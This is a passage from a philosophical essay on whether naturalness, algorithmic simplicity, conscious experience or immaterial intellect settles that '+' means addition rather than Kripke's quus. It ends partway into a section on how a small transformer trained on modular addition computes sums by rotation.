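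Many readers have taken this to mean that one mathematical function is objectively more natural than another. In *Against Magnetism* (2013), Schwarz denies that Lewis ever suggested this, and notes that Theodore Sider cited the supposed claim as a precedent for extending naturalness to logic and mathematics. Schwarz is right about the wording, because Lewis compared two things that people do. A comparison of activities is also easier for a naturalist to accept than a comparison of functions. Someone who adds by columns does the same small thing at every column, and her steps resemble each other as physical events.

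But people add by sliding beads on an abacus, counting on their fingers, or writing columns of digits, and these activities have little in common except that they produce the sum. If adding in general is a natural activity, that seems to be because the addition function is natural. If only column addition is natural, the theory explains which marks people should write, but not yet which numbers the marks stand for.

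### Sentences too long to use

Nine years later, in *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis (1992) faced a version of the same problem about whole languages. He had held that people speak a language by trying to utter its sentences only when they are true, and by trusting others to do the same. He admits that this covers very little of any language, because almost all sentences are too long for anyone to utter. These include equations between trillion-digit numerals, so the problem includes the sceptic's inaccessible sums.

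Lewis's solution was extrapolation. Use settles what the shorter sentences mean, those meanings settle the rules of the grammar, and the rules settle what the other sentences mean. He granted that many grammars fit the sentences in use, but called some of them "bent". One bent grammar for English adds the rule that any expression with more than forty occurrences of "cabbage" is a sentence meaning that God is great. Extrapolation follows the straight rules instead. In a footnote, he considered whether a bent grammar might somehow be written into the brain, and thought that straight extrapolation would give the right answers even then.

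On Lewis's view, someone would still mean addition even if a hidden mechanism in her brain would make her write 5 after a trillion columns. The dispositional defence of column addition implies that she would not, because it relies on what she would actually do next. Lewis's verdict is plausible for a public language, which linguists describe without examining brains. It is less plausible for her own thoughts, because the mechanism is part of her and would affect her answers if she lived long enough.

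Lewis warned that we cannot explain meaning by straightness and then define straight rules as those with short statements in our language. Schwarz thinks Lewis was too quick to call this circular, since the shortest English grammar would contain none of the overlong sentences whose meanings are in doubt. This may work for "cabbage", but it does not help with "+", because the shortest grammar would include the rule that "+" stands for the sum, and that rule is just as short if "sum" means a quus-like function.

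Schwarz also doubts that it would be so bad if the overlong sentences had no definite meaning, since nobody has any interesting convention about them. In arithmetic, however, people do use the short recursion equations, and these determine the answer to every long sum if "every" and "next" have their ordinary meanings. Someone who denied that the long sums have a definite meaning would therefore have to say that at least one of those words lacks its ordinary meaning.

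### Naturalness and reasonable belief

Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that for Lewis, naturalness affects meaning only indirectly. It affects which beliefs are reasonable. Charitable interpreters credit people with reasonable beliefs, and those beliefs help settle what their words mean. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, read Lewis differently, citing his letters as evidence that he did accept reference magnetism as a theory of words.

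Weatherson separates two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. Sharing a metaphysically natural property makes things objectively similar, and such properties appear in the laws of nature. Epistemically natural properties are ones people can reasonably generalise about from a sample, without first having evidence that this works. Colours play no central role in the laws of nature, but someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably conclude that all emeralds are green. Being an electron is metaphysically natural, but someone who didn't know this would have no good reason to generalise from the mass of one electron to the mass of others. Weatherson thinks the epistemic kind is the one that matters for meaning.

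This suits arithmetic quite well. A pupil who has seen her teacher work many sums below 57 can reasonably expect "125" for "68 + 57", and would need special evidence to expect "5". So it is more charitable to interpret both as meaning plus, even if neither abstract function has a special feature that the other lacks. But a naturalist will ask what makes the pupil's expectation reasonable. Weatherson allows that epistemic naturalness may depend on how human beings generalise. If so, it is a natural fact, but creatures who generalised differently might mean quus by the same marks. He also reports that Lewis believed in some basic facts about what is rational, and a theory that relies on those must explain where they come from.

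Weatherson considers the popular formula that meaning is use plus naturalness a good rule of thumb but a false theory. He discusses a construction by J. Robert G. Williams that interprets everything an ordinary person says as a true description of a mathematical model, in very natural terms. On this interpretation, when O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, he is making a claim about the model. Weatherson replies that when Daniels, who wants a beer, hears this and walks to the fridge, his action makes sense only if the sentence is about beer. The example shows that if mathematical things are highly natural, a theory that gives naturalness too much weight could assign them as meanings to words that have nothing to do with mathematics.

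### What could make a function natural

Lewis thought that some properties, such as unit charge, are perfectly natural, and that we discover which ones mainly through physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. He admitted in a letter, which Schwarz discusses in *Lewis on magnetism*, that he had no worked-out measure of complexity.

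Neither plus nor quus has an obvious definition in physical terms. In everyday physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, but defining addition as the operation that yields the mass of the whole faces two problems. That operation combines masses rather than numbers, and it yields no total greater than the mass of the universe. Defining each function by a list of its values would not help either, because both lists are infinite. Sider has raised the same difficulty for green and grue, which may have only infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental physics and would then be equally natural.

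The recursion equations define addition without mentioning anything physical, so a theorist might measure the length of definitions in a mathematical language instead. The result then depends on which words are basic in that language.

| Basic words | What plus needs | What quus needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, next, less than | the two recursion equations | the same equations and a clause about 57 and 5 |
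| 0, next, less than, plus | one word | a clause about 57 and 5 |
| 0, next, less than, quus | the two recursion equations | one word |

The first row isn't neutral, because the sceptic can do the same thing to "next". Let *nexx* be the same as next, except that it takes one huge number back to 0. We can also define next as the same as nexx, except that where nexx gives 0, next gives the only number that nexx never gives. Each definition needs one exception.

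Lewis met this problem in his account of laws of nature. On that account, the laws are roughly the regularities in the simplest and most informative true theory. A theorist could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in any world where her theory holds, and then state the whole theory as "Everything is F". Lewis's remedy was to require that a theory's basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. Applying this remedy to arithmetic requires already having ranked "next" above "nexx".

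One difference between plus and quus does not depend on vocabulary. Quus never gives a value above 112, and it treats all inputs above 56 alike. Swapping 113 and 114 would therefore leave quus unchanged, so no definition that uses only quus and logic can distinguish them. The swap would change plus, since 113 + 1 = 114. Plus therefore cannot be defined from quus by logic alone, although quus can be defined from plus. But the sceptic could instead propose a function that equals the sum for every pair of numbers except one inaccessible pair, for which it gives 5. Using this function to add 1 always yields the next number, so the recursion equations recover plus from it. Also, a contrived function that encoded every sum together with some arbitrary infinite list could be used to define plus but could not be defined from it, and this would hardly make it more natural than plus.

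Computer scientists measure length more precisely. The *algorithmic complexity* of a function, relative to a programming language, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The *invariance theorem*, which dates from the 1960s, limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a number c such that, for every computable function f,

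complexity of f in A ≤ complexity of f in B + c

To see why, suppose a programmer writes a translator in A, of length c, that can run any program written in B. She can then compute f in A by putting the translator in front of the shortest B program for f. This adds c to the program's length, and c depends on the two languages but not on f.

Let c be the length of the longer of the two translators between languages A and B. If one function is more complex than another by more than 2c in A, it is also more complex in B. A version of quus whose threshold is a number with a million random digits is therefore more complex than addition in all the usual languages, since the translators between them are much shorter than a million digits. In any one language, only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length, so all but finitely many of the sceptic's functions are more complex than addition.

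But the sceptic needs only one surviving rival. The definitions of plus and quus differ by a short clause, and a program that translates between two languages is usually much longer, so the theorem allows two languages to rank plus and quus in opposite orders. Anyone can build a general-purpose language with a one-letter command for quus. An inaccessible threshold can also be simple, since 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ has a short name. The theorem limits how much a function's complexity can differ between two given languages, but it doesn't determine which language to use. A naturalist could choose the language whose basic operations are basic for the brain. She would then have to explain which operations the parts of the brain perform, and Boghossian argued that this is as hard as explaining what the person means.

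Usefulness in science gives an objective reason to prefer plus to some of its rivals, but not to all of them. The total charge of two bodies is the sum of their charges. A physicist who used quus would have to say that 68 units and 57 units make 5, and she could save the law only by adding exceptions to it. The same problem arises for any rival whose threshold lies among quantities that occur in nature. It does not arise for a rival that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any quantity of anything, because the law is true with either function. The physicist would prefer the simpler function, but simplicity is what we were trying to explain.

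Addition is not always the most useful function in physics. In relativity, two speeds in the same direction, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine as (u + v) / (1 + uv). For cars, the result is too close to the ordinary sum for any speedometer to show the difference. When a motorist writes "30 + 30" to combine the speeds of two cars, it is more plausible that she means addition and is very slightly wrong about the cars than that she means this function. But if usefulness in physics decided what people mean, she might mean the function.

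### Copies that are equally simple

Even a perfect measure of simplicity would leave some choices open. Suppose we relabel the numbers so that "3" names the number 7 and "7" names the number 3. In the usual terms, the new "+" has exceptions involving 3 and 7. But the relabelled language has its own "next", which puts 7 after 2, 4 after 7, 3 after 6 and 8 after 3. Using that "next", the recursion equations define the new "+" as briefly as they define the old one. The two series have the same structure, so no measure that depends only on structure can rank them. To break the tie, a theorist would have to hold that the number 3 has some further feature that makes it the right number to follow 2.

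Whether Ernie's or Johnny's sets are the more natural choice depends on how much weight "next" and "less than" each get. If membership is the natural relation among sets, Johnny has the simpler "next", because his next number after x is just the set containing x, while Ernie's also contains the members of x. Ernie has the simpler "less than", because one of his numbers is less than another exactly when it is a member of it, while Johnny has to follow a chain of members of any length. If Johnny's sets turned out to be more natural, it would follow that 17 has only one member, and it is hard to believe that anyone could discover this by comparing definitions.

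The circuits from the discussion of computation divide in the same way. Naturalness can favour the labelling that makes the eight-bit circuit an adder. But the gate computes "and" under one labelling and "or" under the other. Swapping true and false turns each operation into the other, so a measure of naturalness that treats truth and falsehood alike cannot favour either.

### "Something" and "everything"

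In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider proposes an answer to the question of which language to use. In his view, the world has an objective structure, and a true description can still fall short because it uses the wrong concepts. Replying to critics, Sider compares physicists' words such as "charge" and "mass" with artificial words that are related to them as "grue" is to "green". Many philosophers accept this much for predicates, and Sider extends it to logical words. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his basic vocabulary includes first-order logic, identity and set membership as well as the concepts of basic physics.

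If Sider is right, one row in the table of definitions is privileged. Mathematicians can define the numbers and addition from set membership, and quus-like functions, including those that differ from addition only for inaccessible numbers, then need extra clauses. Sider's extension also fills a gap in Lewis's reply to Putnam. In his simplest case, Lewis supposed that the interpretation of the logical words "somehow takes care of itself". Schwarz objects that an account on which words have whatever natural meanings make accepted theory true works only if something else first settles what the logical words mean.

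In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud argues that natural meanings for predicates cannot do this. He treats "something" as a function from properties to claims, which takes the property of being a dog to the claim that there is a dog. He then assumes that at least one claim is ineffable, meaning that no sentence of the language expresses it. English without words such as "know" could not express the claim that someone knows that grass is green, and presumably a richer language could express claims that English cannot. Let p be an ineffable claim. No phrase in the language expresses the property of being such that p, because anyone who could attribute that property to a thing could express p.

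Sud gives "something" a twisted meaning. It works normally with every property except the one speakers have no phrase for, and with that property it yields the claim that monkeys fly. Since speakers have no phrase for the property to combine with "something", no sentence changes its truth conditions. All names and predicates also keep their ordinary meanings. Neither use nor the naturalness of predicates therefore favours the ordinary "something", and Sud concludes that a reference magnetist must also rank the meanings of logical words. He concedes that there may be no ineffable claims if speakers can talk about properties as things, but he thinks determinate reference should not depend on whether they can.

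Open-ended rules of inference offer another way out. Suppose that p is true and that someone later coins a phrase for being such that p. From "Rex is such that p", she could infer "something is such that p". On the twisted meaning of "something", this conclusion means that monkeys fly, so the rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Like McGee's argument about "every", this argument assumes that "something" would keep its meaning when the language grew.

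Sud's other result affects predicates themselves. He takes a predicate that cannot apply to anything, such as "non-self-identical", and lets it stand for a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have, perhaps a property of some kind of particle that our universe lacks. He claims that changing the meanings of the logical words to compensate preserves the truth conditions of every sentence. Since the new meaning is at least as natural as the old one, a naturalness ranking that covers only predicates does not give even predicates determinate meanings.

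Neither result changes which sums are true, because Sud's twisted meanings give every sentence, however long, the same truth value as the ordinary ones, so "68 + 57 = 125" stays true. An argument from Sider, which Sud quotes, is a greater threat to arithmetic. It concerns a word that behaves like "everything" in the sentences people have used so far but bizarrely in new ones. The recursion equations are about every number, so anyone who relies on them to exclude quus-like functions must also exclude Sider's word, either by appealing to natural meanings for logical words or in some other way.

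### Whether this is still naturalism

If addition is more natural than quus, and would be even if there were no thinkers, a naturalist can use that fact to explain meaning without presupposing meaning. Lewis thought that being the content of a thought consists partly in being natural, much as being a law of nature consists in belonging to the best theory. He did not think that natural properties attract thoughts, or that people happen to prefer them. His view has an advantage over causal theories because it doesn't require functions to have effects.

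Ranking functions or sets by naturalness fails a stricter test from Warren and Waxman, who required that an explanation of mathematical meaning not rely essentially on abstract objects. Sider holds that logical words represent the world's structure rather than pick out entities. Goldwater (2014), in *Sider's Third Realm*, argues that this distinction does not hold up and that Sider needs an exotic realm of logical entities like Frege's.

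The success of physics also gives no reason to think that ordinary mathematics is more natural than a rival that differs only for numbers larger than any physical quantity. Physicists have grounds for thinking that charge is natural, because theories that use it explain more. Sider can say the same about set membership, since physics will probably need it. But a physical theory would explain just as much if it used the rival mathematics.

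If his solution meant accepting more distinctions as primitive than some philosophers had hoped, Lewis wrote, "so be it". A naturalist unwilling to accept them for mathematics can keep Weatherson's epistemic naturalness and tie it to how people actually generalise. That would exclude quus with a threshold of 57, because people who have seen small sums expect larger ones to go the same way. But for numbers that nobody can reach, both addition and a quus-like function would again fit that expectation.

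## Whether conscious experience settles what is meant

Someone who meant a quus-like function could have the same upbringing and teachers as everyone else, and she would give the same answer to every sum she could work out. Theories that explain content by facts like these have therefore had trouble ruling out such functions. Some philosophers think these theories leave out the thinker's consciousness. When a person consciously thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125, there is something it is like for her to think it, and perhaps this experience makes her thought a thought about addition.

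*Cognitive phenomenology* is what it is like to think or understand something, apart from any accompanying imagery and sensation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* illustrates it with an example from Elijah Chudnoff. A reader wonders whether "If a < 1, then 2 − 2a > 0" is true, and then sees why it is. If a is less than 1, then 2a is less than 2, so subtracting 2a from 2 leaves a positive number. She may also say the sentence silently to herself, picture the symbols and feel pleased. Believers in cognitive phenomenology think that her experience includes something more than these, and sceptics deny it.

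Even if the believers are right, the extra element might be the same whatever she had understood. *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology*, a survey article, mentions a possible general "Aha!" feeling that has no connection with any particular content. Such a feeling could not distinguish plus from times, let alone plus from quus. Experience can settle content only if a stronger claim is true, that having a certain experience guarantees having a thought with a certain content. As the article puts it, if someone is thinking that 17 is a prime number, so is anyone whose experience is exactly like hers.

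Pitt (2024) argues in *The Quality of Thought* that thinking is a kind of experience, as different from seeing and hearing as they are from each other. He holds that the contents of thoughts are varieties of this experience, roughly as scarlet and crimson are varieties of red.

### The argument from elimination

George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson have argued for the stronger claim by eliminating the alternatives. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets out their argument in steps, which come to this:

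- There are determinate facts about what people think and mean.
- Physical facts do not settle what people think and mean.
- If physical facts do not settle it, only cognitive phenomenology could.
- So cognitive phenomenology settles what people think and mean.

Most naturalists deny that the physical facts leave content open. Warren thinks that composite dispositions settle it, Millikan appeals to biological purposes, and Lewis also appeals to how natural the candidate meanings are. Pautz complains that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute these proposals one by one nor give a reason why all of them must fail. Boghossian's argument from finiteness partly supplies such a reason, but it is less effective against Lewis, who thinks that content depends partly on the candidate functions themselves.

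The claim that only cognitive phenomenology is left is harder to defend. Pautz himself thinks that sensory experience, together with facts about how people behave and reason, is enough to give thoughts their determinate contents. Another view, which philosophers trace to Franz Brentano, is that facts about meaning are basic and have no explanation in other terms. Boghossian pointed out in 1989 that this view answers Kripke's sceptic. Someone who holds it can say that people determinately mean addition even if meaning addition feels like nothing. So a person could accept all the argument's claims about determinacy and physics and still see no reason to bring in experience.

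W. V. Quine rejected the premise that thoughts have determinate contents, and others accept it for beliefs about what people see but not for beliefs about numbers or electrons. Horgan and Graham answer that determinacy is "just obvious". Pautz replies by imagining a community whose members match us in body, behaviour and sensory experience but have no cognitive phenomenology. These people also say that their thoughts obviously have determinate contents. Horgan and Graham's own theory implies that these people are mistaken, so being sure that our thoughts have determinate contents is poor evidence that they do. Horgan and Graham could say that our certainty, unlike theirs, comes from the experience itself, but that assumes the theory they are defending.

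Pitt also argues from self-knowledge. A person usually knows what she is consciously thinking without inferring it from her behaviour, and Pitt thinks this requires each thought to have its own distinctive feel. Pautz answers that direct awareness need not be awareness of a feeling. Bertrand Russell, for example, held that people are directly acquainted with the fact that two and two are four. Self-knowledge is also of limited help with addition. A person may be certain that she means plus by "+", but someone who meant a quus-like function by both "+" and "plus" would say the same thing with equal certainty, and she would be right.

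### Mary and the meaning of "plus"

Experience could be part of a naturalistic theory of content only if experience is itself a natural phenomenon. Pitt recommends remaining agnostic about how experience relates to the brain, and he trusts what people know about their thoughts by introspection more than he trusts naturalism. He recalls that Fodor called it "intellectual suicide" to commit to an essential link between content and experience.

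Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary is the best-known argument that experience is not physical. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she learns a new fact, not all facts are physical.

In 2012 the philosopher Philip Goff adapted the story to addition. His Mary studies a man who hears someone say "plus" and understands it. She knows every physical fact about the inside of his head, but she cannot tell from these facts whether he experiences the word as meaning plus or quus. If she could share his experience, she would know. Goff assumes that consciousness depends only on what goes on inside the head at the time, so he concludes that she would learn a non-physical fact.

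Goff concluded that it is extremely difficult to be a physicalist (someone who thinks that all facts are physical) and believe in this kind of cognitive phenomenology. Physicalists usually explain content by things outside the head, such as causes or evolutionary history, and his assumption about consciousness rules out these explanations. But a physicalist can take the argument as a reason to deny that the man experiences any meaning when he hears "plus", and say that Mary cannot tell what he means because nobody has told her how he learned the word or how he uses it.

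Bradford Saad reassessed the argument in 2024. He agrees that cognitive phenomenology supports *dualism*, the view that experiences exist in addition to physical states and are distinct from them, but he rejects much of Goff's reasoning. Some theories place part of an experience outside the head, for instance by treating seeing as a relation to the thing seen. Many people who accept cognitive phenomenology also deny that anyone experiences a meaning as specific as plus. And physicalism does not imply that the physical facts alone rule out every extra non-physical thing. They rule out ghosts, for example, only if we add that nothing else exists. Physicalists can therefore allow that Mary needs the same addition before she can rule out that the man experiences "plus" as meaning quus.

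Saad therefore gives Mary all the physical facts, inside and outside the head, and all the facts about the man's sensory experience. He thinks she would still learn something if she gained access to the man's cognitive phenomenology. This version is harder for physicalists to answer in one respect. Many physicalists say that Jackson's Mary learns an old fact through a new concept, which people acquire by seeing red. If concepts themselves partly consist of cognitive phenomenology, physicalists have to explain that new concept too, and they face the same problem again.

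These changes strengthen the argument, but it is no longer about addition in particular. Saad's Mary could learn that there is something it is like to understand a word without learning which function the word stands for. Saad says he cannot detect any difference between experiencing "plus" as meaning plus and experiencing "minus" as meaning minus. If a believer in cognitive phenomenology cannot tell these apart, it is hard to see how introspection could distinguish plus from a function that matches it for every number anyone will ever consider.

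Pautz poses a dilemma that does not depend on Mary. Let P be the experience that supposedly makes someone think that two plus two is four. If P is identical to a brain state, a brain that had always been in a vat and never counted anything would have the thought whenever it was in that state. But no physical relation that naturalists have proposed links such a brain to addition. If P is identical to a pattern of causes and dispositions, the theory faces the same finiteness problem as any other dispositional theory, and adding that the pattern has a feel does not supply the missing fact.

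The remaining possibility is that P is not physical in either way, and Pautz thinks most defenders of the view are committed to this. They then need a basic principle connecting a certain brain state with an experience of plus rather than quus, and further principles for other thoughts. Nothing explains these principles. Pautz thinks that needing so many basic laws is a strong reason to disbelieve the theory, though not a refutation, since everyone has to accept some. The problem is worse for a naturalist, because a basic law linking the brain to plus assumes the connection she set out to explain.

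### What a momentary experience could contain

Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "+" is an experience with a special quality. He imagined having a peculiar headache whenever he thought of the "+" sign. If asked for 68 + 57, he could not work out from the headache whether to answer "125" or "5", and the sceptic could say that a person who meant quus would have that headache.

Defenders of cognitive phenomenology reply that the experience of thinking is not like a headache. Some experiences already seem to be about something. When a person sees a plate, it looks round, and she does not first have a blank sensation and then interpret it as roundness. This is a fair reply to the headache comparison, but it leaves open how an experience that lasts a second or two could be about addition.

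A conscious experience of meaning addition cannot contain the answers to all sums. Someone who thinks about plus does not run through even a hundred sums, and most sums are too long for her to think about. Kripke also considered the proposal that meaning addition is a basic mental state unlike any sensation. He asked whether we can conceive of a finite state, in a finite mind, that the sceptic could not interpret in a quus-like way.

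The experience might instead contain a rule. The recursion equations for addition are short enough to grasp in a moment, and they settle every sum if "next" and "every" have their ordinary meanings. The experience would then have to settle the meanings of only a few words. But suppose one person thinks about every number, and another thinks about every number up to a limit so high that neither ever considers a particular number beyond it. Neither will ever have an image, an expectation or a surprise that the other would not have in the same circumstances. If their experiences differ, the difference has no effect on anything else in their conscious lives.

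The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that experience can make content determinate without any further means. Asked how, he answers, "It just can." He holds that a God who looked into his mind could see, without looking at his surroundings, that he was thinking about the number 2. A theorist might defend this by pointing out that nobody can say how an experience of red is of red, either. But people can tell red from green, which gives them a reason to think that the two experiences differ.

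Some differences in experience may go unnoticed. If a strip of paint changes gradually from red to orange, two neighbouring points can look exactly alike. A person can still find out that they differ by comparing each with a third point further along that matches one and not the other. No such comparison is available for plus and a quus-like function with an inaccessible threshold, because every comparison a person makes will involve numbers below that threshold. The theorist can still insist that the experiences differ, but then she cannot also use introspection as evidence that people mean addition determinately, since introspection would be the same either way.

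Pautz also imagines a change in a baby's brain that gives it, for a few seconds, exactly the experience that makes an adult think that two plus two is four. The baby is otherwise unchanged, so it cannot count. If experience settles content, the baby is thinking that two plus two is four. Pautz finds this absurd, since he thinks that nobody can have that thought without abilities such as counting.

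The philosopher Charles Siewert considered a similar case in 1998 and called it impossible, because he held that cognitive experiences occur only as parts of a larger whole. Pautz asks why this would be so if cognitive experience is distinct from every kind of sensory experience. Sights and sounds are distinct, and any sight can occur with any sound. A defender could reply that the connection is simply necessary, as some philosophers say that nothing could have an electric charge without behaving as charged things do, but this adds more unexplained principles to the theory. A forthcoming paper, *Cognitive Phenomenology*, instead argues that cognitive experiences could be combined with different sensory experiences and abilities.

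Even if thinking about addition requires certain abilities, those abilities don't rule out quus-like functions. A person's ability to count and add is the same whether they mean addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for people to reach. An experience that singled out addition would have to contribute something that these abilities do not.

### Getting from sensory experience to numbers

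Some philosophers think that experience is the source of all content but doubt that abstract thinking has an experience of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, theories that begin with experience can hold that some states have their content because of what it is like to be in them, while others get it through some connection with those states. *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* accordingly proposes first showing that experience settles what people perceive, then explaining other content by how it relates to perception. But Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that what it is like to be in a state determines any content outside perception.

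Mental images do not settle which number a thought is about. Most people can picture five trees in a row, but hardly anyone can picture exactly fifty, and nobody can picture 5,000. Yet people understand the difference between 5,000,000 trees and 4,999,999 as easily as the difference between five and four. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) takes this example from an older textbook and compares it with one from René Descartes. Descartes observed that we can understand what a figure with 1,000 sides is but cannot form an image of it that differs from our image of a figure with 10,000.

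Angela Mendelovici argues that thoughts about abstract matters have very little content of the basic, experienced kind. They have the rest *derivatively*, because of what the thinker would, on reflection, take them to mean. This describes ordinary arithmetic quite well. A person adding up a bill has hardly anything in mind besides numerals, but if asked what adding is, she could say it is like counting on from one number by another.

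But her explanation would use the words "count" and "number", whose content would also be mostly derivative. If she kept explaining, she would end with things she can experience, such as small groups of objects or the next word in a list, and with her readiness to carry on in the same way. The finiteness objection applies to that readiness as it does to other dispositions. So derived content can explain why her thought is about adding and not multiplying, but it cannot be more determinate than the facts from which she derives it.

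Pautz's own proposal combines Lewis's theory of interpretation with the view that all determinate content comes from sensory experience, whose own content does not reduce to physical facts. Such a theory can treat a person's experiences as the evidence that her beliefs have to fit. For example, if she sees flocks join and hears people count them, she believes whatever it is reasonable to believe given these experiences.

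This combination has an advantage over Lewis's account alone. Putnam could reinterpret all of a person's words at once because he took nothing about their content as given. If her experience already presents her with round things and groups of three, it rules out an interpretation on which "three" refers to cherries.

But experience gives no guidance about numbers too large for anyone to encounter, so here the theory must rely entirely on standards of reasonable belief. It would be odd for someone who has only ever seen sheep add up to think that they stop doing so at some inaccessible number. If it is a basic fact that such a belief is unreasonable, the theory excludes quus-like functions. Pautz can accept a basic fact about reason because he is not offering a reduction, but a naturalist would have to explain it. As with Weatherson's account of naturalness, an explanation based on how people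 actually generalise would bring back the problem that what people do is limited.

### Ross and Feser on formal thinking

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, starts, like Graham, Horgan and Tienson, from the conviction that thoughts are determinate and physical facts are not. His conclusion is that some thinking is not a wholly physical process. He argues as follows:

- Some thinking, such as adding or reasoning by modus ponens, has a determinate form.
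- No physical process has a determinate form of this kind.
- So such thinking is not a wholly physical process.

In Ross's view, someone who squares 4 must be doing something that would also give the square of any other number. Otherwise she has produced 16 without squaring. Similarly, someone who reasons by modus ponens must reason in a way that can never lead from truths to a falsehood, even in cases too long for her to consider. If her reasoning were as much a case of some unreliable pattern as of any valid one, it would not be valid.

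To support the claim about physical processes, Ross adapts quus. His function equals the sum for 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that. An adding machine that wears out within a century fits this function as well as it fits addition. Running the machine forever would not settle which function it computes, he argues, because another function might agree with addition for all even numbers and differ from it for some odd ones. And however long the machine ran, it could not do both everything it does and everything it might have done instead.

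Kripke's sceptic says that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross thinks there is such a fact, and that the machine does not add. He argues that adding excludes computing any incompatible function, and that nothing in the machine excludes this. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. Since people do add, he concludes that they are not merely physical things.

Feser defends this argument and separates it from arguments about consciousness. On the Aristotelian view he favours, physical processes cannot form concepts or reason with them. Feeling pain, however, is a bodily state, and material things can be directed at something, as a dog's desire is directed at food and the phosphorus in a match head is directed at producing flame. Feser holds that sensations and images always accompany thinking but that concepts do not reduce to them, so he would not look for addition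 in what thinking is like.

One reply to Ross is that people only approximate addition, as real doors approximate perfect rectangles. Ross answers that we could not then explain the success of logic and mathematics. He also thinks the reply undermines itself, because anyone who says that people never really add has to think of addition to say so, and so has a thought that is definitely about that function.

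Peter Dillard has criticised Ross's use of Kripke. One difficulty is that Kripke's sceptic lets a person search her whole mind, not just the physical facts about her. If she finds nothing there that singles out plus, attributing her thinking to an immaterial intellect does not seem to help, because an immaterial act of adding 2 and 3 is still a single act that concerns 2 and 3. Ross says that the whole function is present in that act, but his only explanation of how it could be is that the act has the right form.

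Feser maintains that there is no real conflict with Kripke once we distinguish the intellect from sensation and imagery. This distinction answers Kripke's objection to treating meaning as an experience like a headache, but not his question about meaning as a basic mental state, which he raised for states that are not sensations.

Thomas Aquinas argued similarly that the intellect is immaterial because its thoughts are universal. Robert Pasnau objects that Aquinas infers a feature of the thought from a feature of what the thought is about. A thought about infinitely many sums need not be infinite in any way, just as the word "enormous" is not enormous. Ross can answer that he is describing the activity of adding, not its subject matter.

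But this makes Ross's starting point easier to dispute. Signing one's name can be an act of buying a house because of the contract, the law and what happened beforehand, even though nothing in the pen's movement alone makes it a purchase. A naturalist can similarly say that an act of thinking is an act of adding because of the thinker's training and dispositions, or because addition is the most natural function that fits them. Ross requires the function to be present in the single act, which excludes such theories before anyone has examined them. To the extent that they fail, it is because of the objections to each theory.

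### Accepting indeterminacy

A naturalist can still respond as Quine did, by saying that physical facts leave some content open and that nothing else settles it. Pautz describes a moderate version of this view, on which a belief about something in plain view has a determinate content because it is so close to sensory experience, while arithmetical beliefs are radically indeterminate.

On this view, "+" does not single out addition from the other functions that fit the thinker's life equally well. This is less damaging than it sounds, because "68 + 57 = 125" is true on every candidate meaning, and the student with two textbooks still owes $125. The woman who forgets to carry also makes a mistake on every candidate if, as most theories allow, mistakes that her own checking would correct do not count towards what she means. Horgan and Graham call determinacy obvious, probably because of ordinary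 cases like these, but someone who accepts indeterminacy agrees about all of them.

Ross would object that she cannot state her view, because saying that "+" might stand for plus or for a quus-like function requires having both functions determinately in mind. But she only needs to know that the functions differ. Someone looking at an old photograph can know that Ann and Beth are different girls even if nothing in it shows which is which. It also doesn't matter if other words in her statement, such as "every", are indeterminate. People can truly say that no exact number of grains makes a heap, using the vague word "heap".

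However, the indeterminacy is hard to confine to "+". Because of the recursion equations, it must also extend to "next" or "every". If it extends to "every", it presumably also affects thoughts about every star or every mushroom.

Accepting this much indeterminacy also creates a problem within mathematics. Mathematicians have not proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that the only exception is too large for anyone to write down, even with special notation, and that no proof of its existence is short enough for anyone to read. Most mathematicians would say that the claim is then simply false, whether or not anyone could find out. Someone who accepts the indeterminacy may have to say instead that the claim is false on some candidate meanings of "every" and true on others.

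## What networks that do arithmetic have been found to compute

Boghossian's list of natural facts that might settle which function a person means by "+" ended with the inner workings of the brain. Nobody can follow a sum neuron by neuron through a living brain, but researchers can follow one through an *artificial neural network*, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's answers match a set of examples. Nobody writes a method of adding into the network, so researchers have to work out what method the weights carry out. They can read every number inside the network during a calculation, and change some of them to see what happens to the answer.

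### Adding by turning through angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 *modulo 113*. Counting modulo 113 returns to 0 at 113, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 68 + 57 is 12, not 125. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible addition problems.

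The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. It began answering nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. In these experiments it occurred only when training included a penalty on large weights.

The trained network adds by rotation. It represents each number by a position on each of five circles, which differ in how far apart they place consecutive numbers. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, further round than the one before. Leaving out complete turns, 68 is at 152.9° and 57 is at 22.3°. These angles add up to 175.2°, the position of 12.

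The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them by a formula from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

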